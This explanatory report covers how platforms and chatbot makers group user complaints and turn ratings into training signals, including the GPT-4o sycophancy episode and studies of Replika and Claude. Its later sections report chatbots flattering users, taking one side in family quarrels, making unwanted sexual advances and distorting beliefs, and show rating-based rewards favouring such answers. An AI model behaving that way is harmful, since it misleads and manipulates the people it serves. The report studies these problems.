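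Facebook removed part of a category and later put it back. Its hate-speech policy lists comparisons that it treats as dehumanising. According to Kain and colleagues, the company added casteist examples to the list on 23 September 2020, removed them on 12 October for unspecified reasons and restored them on 28 January 2021. A timeline in the same study gives different dates for the first two changes, but Meta's published change log has entries on the three dates above.

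Caste remained a protected characteristic throughout, so Facebook's reviewers could still remove a post that compared Dalits to animals. But for about three and a half months, the public policy contained no casteist example they could cite. The reporting form presumably didn't change, and a user who reported such a post in November would have had no way of knowing that the examples were gone.

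## Can grouping free-text reports reveal a new kind of harm?

Grouping free-text reports can probably reveal a new kind of harm if enough people complain about it and explain it in their own words. Software can group thousands of short texts by meaning, so a person only has to read a few from each group. AI companies already study chatbot conversations this way. No platform seems to have published a test of the method on its own users' reports, so the evidence comes from chats, posts and app reviews.

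Take the invented pile of 5,500 reports that a classifier left in "other", 600 of them about the same unlisted harm. Suppose that harm is false tributes to the dead. The platform could look for it like this:

1. Collect the reports that users filed under "other" and the ones the classifier couldn't label with confidence.
2. Remove personal data, for example by having a language model summarise each report. "A man called Tom pretends he knew my brother Daniel" becomes "The sender objects to a stranger who invents a friendship with a dead relative."
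3. Turn each summary into a vector, as a classifier does.
4. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts reports with similar vectors into the same group.
5. Show a language model some summaries from each group and ask it for a name and a short description.
6. Have a person read perhaps 20 of the original reports in each group.
7. Compare the group with the existing categories. If one of them fits, the classifier needs fixing. If none does, the policy team has a candidate for a new category.
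8. Repeat this every month and see which groups grow.

The reports in a group can be very similar without being about a harm. In a real set of reports, some of the largest groups would probably be complaints about the app, or about a celebrity whom many people dislike. Somebody at the platform still has to decide whether the conduct described in a group is wrong.

Grouping reports by their free text leaves out reports that have none. The platform could group the reported posts instead, which is close to what *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did with posts that Bluesky's service had labelled. The researchers turned each post's text, pictures and video into a single vector, grouped the posts under each label by theme, and compared the themes with the label's written description. This can show when moderators or software use a label for things its description doesn't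 mention. Grouping posts would probably miss the false tributes, because they look sincere without the sister's explanation.

### How an algorithm decides what counts as a group

With k-means, a common clustering algorithm, the analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each report to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its reports, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every report has to join a group, even if it resembles no other report. With 5,500 reports and 100 groups, the average group has 55 reports, and a handful of unusual complaints will often end up in a group about something else.

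Density-based clustering finds regions where many vectors lie close together, surrounded by emptier space. The analyst doesn't choose the number of groups, and the algorithm can leave isolated reports ungrouped as "noise". This suits "other" reports better than putting every report in a group, since many of them have nothing in common.

The analyst usually has to choose a minimum cluster size, the smallest number of reports that can form a group. With a minimum of 15, a set of 12 nearly identical reports can't form its own group. The algorithm either treats them as noise or includes them in a larger group.

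Lowering the minimum to 5 would let those 12 reports form a group, but it would also create many accidental groups. In theory, 5,500 reports could then form up to 1,100 groups, compared with 366 at a minimum of 15. Reading three reports from each group, at two minutes a report, would take up to 110 hours instead of 37. In practice there would be far fewer groups, but those added by the lower minimum would mostly be small and hard to interpret.

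### Anthropic's Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic built it to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. A small language model summarises each conversation in at most two English sentences, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups the summaries with k-means. To name a group, Clio gives a larger model 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside it, so that the name can reflect what sets the group apart. Analysts browse the groups on a map and can see how their make-up changes over time.

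The estimated cost was about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, 5,500 reports would cost less than $3, and reports are usually much shorter than conversations. Almost all the method's expense would be the time people spend reading.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the correct category out of 20, and 84% of the harmful or unethical ones in the correct category out of 18. They think the second score is lower partly because the model that wrote the harmful conversations was evasive.

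Those scores are encouraging, but the researchers gave Clio the correct top-level categories for this part of the test, so it measured only whether Clio could sort conversations into known categories. That is easier than finding a category nobody has listed. Each harmful topic also had nearly 1,100 conversations on average. When the researchers had Clio generate all its own categories, the results looked mostly sensible, though it grouped many questions about geopolitics with requests for technical support.

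In real use, Clio found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading the conversations one at a time would have had no reason to act. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic already prohibited both activities.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms it hadn't anticipated. Most of the election-related activity it found this way and removed before the 2024 US elections was ordinary political campaigning, which its rules already banned. After releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Anthropic used Clio to better understand the possible harms, but Tamkin and colleagues don't name any that it discovered. Their examples are good evidence that grouping can find unexpected behaviour, but not that it can find a harm that a company has no rule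 against.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside institutions design their own studies with it, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists them as groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A social network could similarly let an outside organisation look for complaints about a particular problem in user reports without giving it the reports themselves.

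### Tools that write the categories themselves

Other tools rely more on a language model to propose categories. *Concept Induction* (2024) presents LLooM, which repeatedly samples texts and proposes increasingly general concepts, each with an explicit test for what belongs to it. For the false tributes, the test might be "Does the sender object to an invented relationship with someone who has died?" A moderator can assess and dispute such a test much more easily than a group of vectors. The paper reports that LLooM's concepts were better than those of topic models, an older method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

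TnT-LLM (2024) has a language model write a taxonomy and then classify texts. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) used the taxonomy-writing step as a baseline on software engineering data. It also tested CLIMB, which clusters job advertisements before building a taxonomy of occupations from them. TnT-LLM and CLIMB both let the user control the number of categories. That is convenient for someone designing a menu, but asking for 20 categories can lead the model to merge a small, strange group into a larger one. *EvoTaxo* (2026) addresses the related problem of updating a taxonomy as new social media posts arrive.

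### Complaints about Replika

The closest thing to a test on real complaints is *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), a study of Google app store reviews of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Many reviewers had complained that the chatbot made unwanted sexual advances.

The researchers began with 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long ones and kept only those that software rated as negative, which left 35,105. They gave GPT-3.5 a definition of online sexual harassment and asked whether each review complained about it. The model flagged 1,040 reviews. People checked them all and rejected 240, leaving 800, or about 0.5% of the original reviews.

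Two researchers then read the reviews without a fixed list of codes and worked out what people were complaining about. In 177 reviews, the chatbot carried on after the user objected. In 93, it started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked the user to pay for a subscription to continue. Some people received a blurred picture, apparently of a nude, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan.

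That last complaint would be hard to file on most reporting forms, because "harassment" leaves out the sales tactic and "scam" leaves out the unwanted advances. The researchers found it because the model had reduced 35,105 reviews to about a thousand, few enough for two people to read. The model didn't identify the pattern itself, and the researchers didn't use a clustering algorithm.

The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, since journalists had already written about Replika's sexual behaviour. Complaints had been appearing since the app's release in 2017, years before the headlines of early 2023, but never made up more than 2.97% of a month's reviews. The 800 complaints averaged about 11 a month, although they were spread very unevenly.

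A company that tracked these complaints every month could have seen the problem grow. They rose sharply around September 2022, when the chatbot gained the ability to send selfies, and fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. (The text gives the peak as December 2023, which is after the data end, but the timeline points to December 2022.) Namvarpour and colleagues found this pattern afterwards, and the timing can't prove that the selfies caused the complaints, but such a rise would have been a good reason to read the reviews.

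The study probably missed some relevant reviews. The researchers excluded the longest ones to save money on the model, and those may have contained the best descriptions. Apart from a test set of 500, nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had rejected. Of the 800, 317 were too vague to show how the harassment had happened. Many users' reports are presumably just as short.

### A harm with only 12 reports

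Suppose that 12 of the other 4,900 reports come from deaf people who post videos in sign language. Somebody has been copying their videos and adding false subtitles that make the signers seem to say ridiculous things, and the platform has no category for this.

If a moderator reads a random sample of 100 reports from the pile, the chance of missing all 12 is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{5{,}500}\right)^{12} \approx 0.80.$$

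Even a moderator who finds one of them may dismiss it as a strange, isolated complaint. The chance of finding at least two is only about 2%. The table compares this with the chances for two harms that are more common.

| Reports about the harm, out of 5,500 | Average number in a random sample of 100 | Chance of finding at least two | Can form a group if the minimum is 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 11 | Nearly 100% | Yes |
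| 60 | 1 | 30% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.2 | 2% | No |

A person could find the false tributes without clustering, since reading 100 reports would take a bit over three hours and turn up about 11 of them. Clustering is most useful for a harm with around 60 reports, which a small sample could easily miss but an algorithm has a fair chance of grouping.

Neither method works well for the 12 reports about subtitles. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, a moderator would have to read about 1,200 reports, which would take 40 hours. A language model that reads the reports in batches has a similar problem. The software-engineering study split its data into 20 batches for TnT-LLM. With the same split here, batches would average 0.6 subtitle complaints each, and most would contain one or none.

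One remedy is to read the most serious reports first. Clio already has a language model rate how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed well with people's on a sample of 200. But the scale's instructions give self-harm as an example of a 4 and explicit threats of violence as an example of a 5. A model using this scale might give the false subtitles a 2, because they don't resemble any familiar danger. It would be better to have the model rate how badly the sender says the problem has affected them, although calmly written reports would still get lower ratings.

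Another is stratified reading, in which moderators divide the pile by language, country or type of content and read some reports from each part. If all 12 complaints were among 150 reports about subtitled videos, a moderator who read 50 of those would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 12. This works only if somebody chooses a useful way to divide the pile. If the platform divided it by country, the 12 could be scattered among thousands of other reports.

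The platform could also ask the people affected what to look for. An organisation of deaf people could write five typical complaints, and software could list the 100 reports with the most similar vectors. This kind of search doesn't require a minimum number of similar reports, so it could find two as easily as 200. The Replika study used much the same method, with a definition instead of examples, and found complaints that made up 0.5% of the reviews, a larger share than the 12 reports, which make up 0.2% of the pile.

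This seems the most promising remedy for small groups, but the platform has to ask the right people. Deaf users have organisations that could answer, but women whom strangers have filmed with smart glasses, for example, may never have met one another.

If 12 complaints arrive every month, pooling two months gives the algorithm 24, which is enough to form a group. Comparing the months also makes it easier to tell a lasting problem from one bad week. Growth is harder to judge with such small numbers, because a rise from 12 to 18 could easily be due to chance.

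### Groups that form around the wrong thing

Texts about the same subject tend to have similar vectors, even if they describe different wrongs. An algorithm might group complaints about the false tributes with reports of hacked memorial pages, photos of dead bodies and fake funeral collections because they all mention a death, even though they need different responses. A woman's complaint that a stranger claims to be her former boyfriend might end up in a group about dating, although it describes a very similar wrong to the bereaved sister's complaint.

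The platform can reduce this problem by changing the question that the summaries answer. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the question determines which conversations end up close together. A platform could ask what the reported person did and why the sender objects, instead of what the report is about.

Language can cause a similar problem, since an algorithm might group reports together just because they are all in Portuguese. Clio avoids this by writing its summaries in English. Its accuracy on the artificial conversations was above 92% in all 15 languages tested.

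But the summaries also leave out proper nouns to protect privacy, so a complaint about a slur against a particular caste might become one about "offensive language towards a social group", which looks like ordinary hate speech. Summaries can also lose the unusual part of a long complaint. When Clio's summaries of long conversations left something out, they usually kept the more harmful requests. If a deaf user mentions both an insult and the false subtitles, the summary might include only the insult.

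When a language model names groups of reports, the names can repeat the old categories. People who checked Clio's groups of potentially harmful conversations judged 96% of the titles accurate. The most common fault was a title that described the type of harm too generally. For example, a model might name a group of reports about false tributes "impersonation of deceased people". A policy specialist skimming 200 names would see the familiar word "impersonation" and skip the group.

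Clio's instructions call for specific group names, which should help. A platform could also forbid the model to use the names of existing categories, so that it has to describe who did what. Reviewers could read some of a group's reports before seeing its name, which would take no extra work.

Coordinated reporting creates a different kind of false group. If 500 fans of a singer paste the same sentence into reports about a critic's post, they produce 500 nearly identical vectors, which a density-based algorithm will easily group together. Requiring many different senders won't remove the group, because 500 different people sent the reports.

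As in an audit, it helps to count the reported accounts or posts, since 500 reports about one critic look very different from 600 reports about 200 accounts that post false tributes. But the count alone can't show whether the reports reveal a new kind of harm, since the 12 deaf users might all be complaining about the same account.

Bluesky prohibits campaigns to silence speech that its rules allow, but distinguishes them from many people independently reporting something they find harmful. The text of the reports alone may not show the difference. For example, an organisation of deaf people might well give its members a sentence to paste because the form has no suitable option. The platform could count identical reports as one when grouping them, but still have somebody read that one.

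### Privacy rules that hide small groups

A minimum group size also protects privacy, because a description of a group of only three people might reveal who they were. Clio therefore discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, each result must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. With that threshold, a platform would need five months of complaints about the subtitles before the group appeared.

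Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that protecting privacy can hide some important groups, and that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. A very small minority could have a serious problem that never reaches the threshold.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its own rules, it turns off the thresholds, can trace results back to individual accounts, and limits access to a small number of authorised staff. A platform has an even better reason to turn them off when grouping reports. Its moderators already read the full text of each report, so hiding small groups from them protects very little. The platform could search for new harms without a minimum group size and apply one only to what it publishes or shows to other staff.

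It should still be careful with the published results. Annamalai and colleagues showed that several layers of privacy protection can all fail at once.

### Reports that never reach the pile

Grouping only the reports in "other" would miss the 1,400 reports about the new harm that the classifier put under named categories, and any that users themselves filed under a similar harm.

At Clio's rate, grouping all 100,000 reports would cost about $49, so there is little reason to limit the software to the pile. The problem is the staff time needed to review the groups. With an average of 55 reports per group, there would be about 1,800 groups, and reading three reports from each would take about 180 hours.

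The platform could begin with groups whose reports have many different labels. If similar complaints are scattered among impersonation, harassment and spam, probably none of those categories fits well. Anthropic uses a related check on its safety classifiers. It looks for groups of conversations that the classifiers often flag but a language model rates as harmless, and for groups that the model rates as harmful but the classifiers rarely flag. This is how it found that the classifiers kept wrongly flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as dangerous.

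Once someone has found some false tributes among the reports, the rest are much easier to find. A language model can apply a question like LLooM's to every report under "impersonation" and list those where the answer is yes. The Replika researchers threw out 23% of what their model flagged, so a person should check the list before the platform moves or counts any reports.

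## What happens to complaints about a chatbot's answers?

A platform can take down a post that someone reports. Usually only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer sees it, so taking it down would help nobody. But the company that receives the complaint also makes the chatbot, and it can train the model to answer differently. For that it mainly needs ratings it can add up across millions of answers, and written explanations are much harder to add up.

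Suppose a man falls out with his brother over who should look after their father. Every evening for three weeks he describes the quarrel to a chatbot, and each time it tells him that he is being reasonable and his brother selfish. He sends his brother a message that the chatbot drafted, and his brother stops speaking to him. When he rereads the conversations, he notices that the chatbot never asked how his brother saw things. He wants to complain, although no single answer was rude, dangerous or factually wrong.

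### The buttons under an answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users rate an answer as good or bad with buttons underneath it. A bad rating can open a list of reason tags, short preset labels for what went wrong. According to OpenAI, a user who wants to report a ChatGPT answer presses thumbs-down, taps "Select an issue" and chooses "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI's help page doesn't list the other issues, and Anthropic's help pages don't list any tags for Claude.

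Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a form on which users can add a reason and text to their rating, though neither is required. Google recommends choosing a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", because it makes the rating easier to understand. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can submit only the one-click rating.

MobileAction's *Give feedback on responses* lists all six tags that users can choose from when they give feedback on the software company's own assistant. The user picks one. One tag is for answers that are wrong or incomplete, another is for answers that miss the request, and a third is for answers that come slowly or with bugs. The others are "Safety or legal concern", "Style or tone" and "Other".

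None of these tags fits the man's complaint very well, because he got exactly what he asked for. "Style or tone" is probably the nearest, but someone who reads that tag will think he found the answers too chatty or too stiff. Four of the six tags describe product faults and one covers every kind of harm, whereas almost all the named reasons on Bluesky's form are about harm.

Tag lists can change in response to complaints. In *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the thumbs-down menu had gained an option for lazy answers, a common complaint, though this is only one person's observation.

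A new tag wouldn't entirely solve the man's problem, because each button applies to only one answer. His complaint is about three weeks of answers, and each would look fine to a reviewer who saw it alone.

### Who reads the comment

The companies' help pages give different amounts of detail about what happens next:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may use besides the rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The associated conversation, and the last 24 hours of chats if the user has turned off "Keep Activity" |
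| Who may read it | Authorised staff and contractors, for four purposes | Not stated | "Specially trained teams" |
| How long the company keeps it | Not stated | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Can it be used to train models? | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training | Yes | Yes |

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI may also use customer support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training on.

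On a separate page, OpenAI lists the reasons people may look at users' content: to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. If a user who has opted out sends feedback, OpenAI may train on the conversation, but it doesn't say whether its staff may read it.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers look at a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. The model can learn much more from a suggested answer than from a rating. In the man's case, though, a reviewer would have to recognise that a kind, accurate reply was harmful, or at least low-quality, because it left out the brother's side.

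None of these pages shows what share of written comments a person reads, or whether the companies train on the comments themselves or only on the ratings. Anthropic could use Clio to group the comments by meaning, as it does with conversations, but its help pages don't mention this.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. Google also disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This is good for privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would hate a stranger to connect with their name. But if the man started a new conversation every evening, the company would receive his feedback on the last one without the other twenty, and would find it hard to ask him what he meant.

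Anthropic has separate retention rules for conversations that its automated safety systems flag as violations. *How long do you store my data?* limits storage to two years for the text and seven years for the safety classification scores. The company could therefore have a score for a conversation it no longer holds for up to five years. Deleting the text first is sensible for privacy, but if Anthropic added a new category in the fourth year, it could not reread the conversation to see whether it fit.

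### Reporting an answer as harmful

Each company has another way to report serious problems. OpenAI's is a web form for "potential policy violations or illegal content", according to *Report Content*. OpenAI asks people who think something is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists what the company can do about a violation. It can:

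- warn a user or restrict their account
- stop people from sharing something
- block a search result
- limit access to a GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised)
- remove a forum post

These actions all deal with something a user or website has done. None of them changes how ChatGPT replies to the next person who describes a family quarrel. The closest step mentioned on OpenAI's reporting page is that a "Model Quality team" may review reported websites and other content and apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources.

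The appeals process has the same limitation. OpenAI describes it as a way for people to challenge action against their own content or activity, and doesn't mention people whose complaints about an answer led to nothing. OpenAI promises to tell people who send reports whether it took enforcement action "as appropriate", but in the man's case there would be none to report.

Anthropic separates some of these problems. Its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* offers a form for content that breaks its usage policies or local laws, and an email address for safety issues. Anthropic asks people who write to that address to give enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. This is reasonable if Claude has explained how to make a weapon, because staff can ask it again, but three weeks of one-sided advice would be very hard to reproduce. Anthropic has also listed an address for answers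 that are merely "erroneous, biased, or even offensive", which is broad enough for the man to use if he knew about it.

A thumbs-down on Claude seems to count as both a rating and a report of harm. An older page, Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, told users that the button sent such reports to the Trust and Safety team. A newer page on training describes feedback from the same button as material for analysis, research and training. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separates a report of dangerous content from a complaint that a poem was dull.

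Google separates reports from ratings more clearly. Gemini users can choose "Report legal issue" from a separate menu under the answer. Google's office apps also have a "Report" option for problems such as spam, fraud and illegal content, apart from the general buttons for rating suggestions as good or bad. A report of something illegal is therefore less likely to be overlooked among ordinary ratings, but a complaint about a harmful answer that breaks no law may well end up among them.

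The brother may also want to complain, since the chatbot repeatedly called him selfish. He can't rate the answers because the conversations aren't his. If the man sends him a link to one, he can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. He would have to describe the issue and choose its type. Google lets people in some places, including the EU, request corrections to inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. That would help if the chatbot had got his job wrong, but "selfish" is an opinion, and it originally came from the man.

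### How a rating becomes a training signal

OpenAI describes the relevant stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system scores them using reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The system then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

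Nobody has rated these new answers, so the company has to predict what people would think of them. A common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, on people's past judgements (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). OpenAI doesn't specify how it converts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward, but it presumably does something similar.

A thumb can take only two values, so a long and careful complaint counts the same as a careless click. A bigger problem is that people can press the same button for opposite reasons. Suppose a company collects 2,000 ratings on answers about family quarrels. Half the answers were candid and half were flattering, and all the numbers are invented:

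| | Candid answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 780 | 880 |
| Thumbs-down because "it took the other side" | 150 | 0 |
| Thumbs-down because "it agrees with whatever I say" | 0 | 50 |
| Thumbs-down for other reasons | 70 | 70 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 78% | 88% |

Fifty people have described the problem in their comments, but a model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will still learn to favor flattery. Someone could read all 340 negative comments in about 11 hours and would easily notice both kinds of complaint. They would still have to decide that the 50 complaints mattered more than the 150, because the counts don't measure importance.

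Other reward signals can keep flattery in check. Suppose the company's main signal, which measures things like accuracy and good advice, gives the candid answers 0.80 and the flattering ones 0.74. Call this score $P$, the share of thumbs-up $T$, and the weight on the thumbs $w$. The total reward is

$$R = (1 - w)P + wT.$$

With 20% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the candid answers score 0.796 and the flattering ones 0.768. With 50%, the candid answers score 0.79 and the flattering ones 0.81. Once $w$ rises above 37.5%, the model gets a higher reward for flattery, even though users' opinions and the company's principles haven't changed.

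Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are worth including. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and the rating is probably very useful when code is broken or a date is wrong. Ratings are also easy to collect and work in every language, but they are misleading when people like an answer for a bad reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring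 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

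The thumbs ratings were therefore one cause among several. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, emphasizes them most, which fits the first account better than the second. OpenAI published no weights or before-and-after comparison, so outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to test the finished model. Before a release, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will pass this test, because the test has the same bias as the training.

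Experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to each model before launch, and some of them felt that this one's behaviour was "slightly off". Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company had told them to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI's account doesn't quite support this. The man with the estranged brother would have found the same label closest to his complaint.

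The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the testers' doubts fell under a written principle. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so no number on the launch report would have shown a violation.

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease, and it released the update. I can see why, a product manager might reasonably think: a company that held back every model that felt slightly odd to someone would hardly release anything. But OpenAI later called it the wrong decision, and promised several changes:

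- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to its staff's impressions.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model and comment before launch.

The second promise is probably the most useful for a problem that has no name yet, because a tester no longer needs a test for that problem to stop a release. Sycophancy tests may not catch the next strange behaviour. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, meaning people's dependence on the chatbot for support, but in May 2025 it acknowledged that this work wasn't yet part of its release process either.

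Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the comments that users wrote with their ratings. During the first weekend the company monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could include comments or only totals. Some people who tried the update before launch may have complained in writing that it agreed with them too much, but the average rating would not have shown this.

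### Complaints made somewhere else

Users complained about the flattery within days, and OpenAI thanked people who had "spoken up". The product had 500 million weekly users and the change was sudden, so many people noticed it at once. A model that became slightly more agreeable with every update for two years would be harder to catch through complaints, because users would have no recent, noticeably different version to compare it with.

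Other people can read and count complaints made in public. The researchers who studied Replika were able to because its users had complained in app store reviews. The three chatbot companies' help pages give no totals for their reason tags, so outsiders can't see whether complaints about "tone" doubled in a month. Social networks' transparency reports do include numbers, though the reports are often confusing, as the EU figures show.

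People also take complaints to journalists. Georgetown's brief on sycophancy was a response to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". A reporter can ask someone to describe months of conversations and doesn't need to start from a single bad answer.

In Australia, a complaint can go to a regulator. Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026), a page about the company's compliance with an Australian online safety standard, presents the thumbs-down button as the start of a report. It also links to a separate complaint form and explains how to refer a matter to the eSafety Commissioner, who investigates complaints and has legal powers over most online services. The form covers "harmful material or other aspects of the online safety standards". The man could use the form, but he might have trouble persuading anyone that a series of sympathetic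 messages was harmful material.

Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* lists a contact address for European users under the Digital Services Act. The Act's rules on notices were written mainly for users' content, and a shared conversation fits them fairly easily. An answer that the company's own model wrote in a private chat fits less easily, and it would also have to be illegal for the rules to apply.

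*Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, argues that addressing the concerns of people affected by language models requires someone to create and maintain lasting social, technical and institutional structures. A thumbs-down button can collect the brothers' complaint if one of them presses it, but it gives neither any say in how a chatbot should handle family quarrels.

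### Harmful answers that people like

Some users never complain because they are pleased with the answer. Sharma and colleagues, whose two first-named authors work at Anthropic, looked for cases like this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were interested in whether a conversation could lead someone to:

- believe something untrue
- adopt a moral judgement that isn't really their own
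- act against their own values

The researchers call this "disempowerment". Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the ratings mostly measured the potential for harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

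The ratings are fairly approximate. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and the difference between "mild" and "moderate" decides whether a conversation counts in many of the study's results.

The man's conversations would probably count. Users often asked Claude whether they were in the right, and Claude sometimes confidently judged people after hearing only one side, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". In these conversations, users almost always asked for the judgement and rarely disputed it. They also asked for complete messages to send to relatives and partners, and seem to have sent many unchanged.

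Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the conversations that most worried its own researchers.

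Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. People who discuss their marriage may be more grateful for any help than people who are fixing a spreadsheet, and the risky conversations are in the first group. The researchers mention another possibility, that many people do want to hand over decisions. But they also used artificial prompts to test a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for disempowerment higher. Removing users' ratings therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

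In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or a different group of people may have started giving feedback. The December sample is better evidence of how common these conversations are, because it doesn't depend on who chose to rate them.

Some users complained to Claude itself. After sending messages it had drafted, they came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". These complaints describe a harm with no obvious tag, and the people who made them may never have pressed the thumbs-down button. The researchers found signs that someone had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, or otherwise gone against their own values, in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600.

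Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief were more common, at 0.048%. Most of these users never expressed regret. Some ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and they told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Even a perfect search for complaints would have missed them. Sharma and colleagues found them only because they had already decided what a distorted belief would look like in a transcript.

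The researchers' own categories didn't always fit either. One of them, "authority projection", was for users who treat Claude as a superior, for example by calling it "Master". The researchers sorted the 539 conversations with this label into groups, and by reading descriptions of each group they found that many conversations were the reverse, with users making Claude call *them* "Master". The model had given these the closest label available.

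A company could learn more by asking people later. Two weeks after helping someone write a difficult message, the chatbot could ask whether they sent it and whether they would send it again. OpenAI made a related promise in April 2025, when it said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company that followed up this way would have to keep a record of who had asked for help with what. That is harder to reconcile with separating feedback from people's accounts, so it would probably need their permission first. The man with the estranged brother would have a useful answer by then. But somebody who still believed their neighbours were spying on them would presumably give the chatbot another thumbs-up, so asking later would not reveal the problem.

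## Does a missing category wrong the person who complains?

A person whose complaint fits no category may be unlucky, since no list can name every wrong. Some philosophers would say that she may also have suffered an injustice. Miranda Fricker made the best-known argument for this in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Injustice* describes epistemic injustice as a wrong that someone suffers specifically as a knower.

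Fricker describes two forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. In hermeneutical injustice, people have no shared concept for something that happened to a person, which unfairly leaves her unable to make sense of it or to get others to understand it.

### Carmita Wood's claim for unemployment insurance

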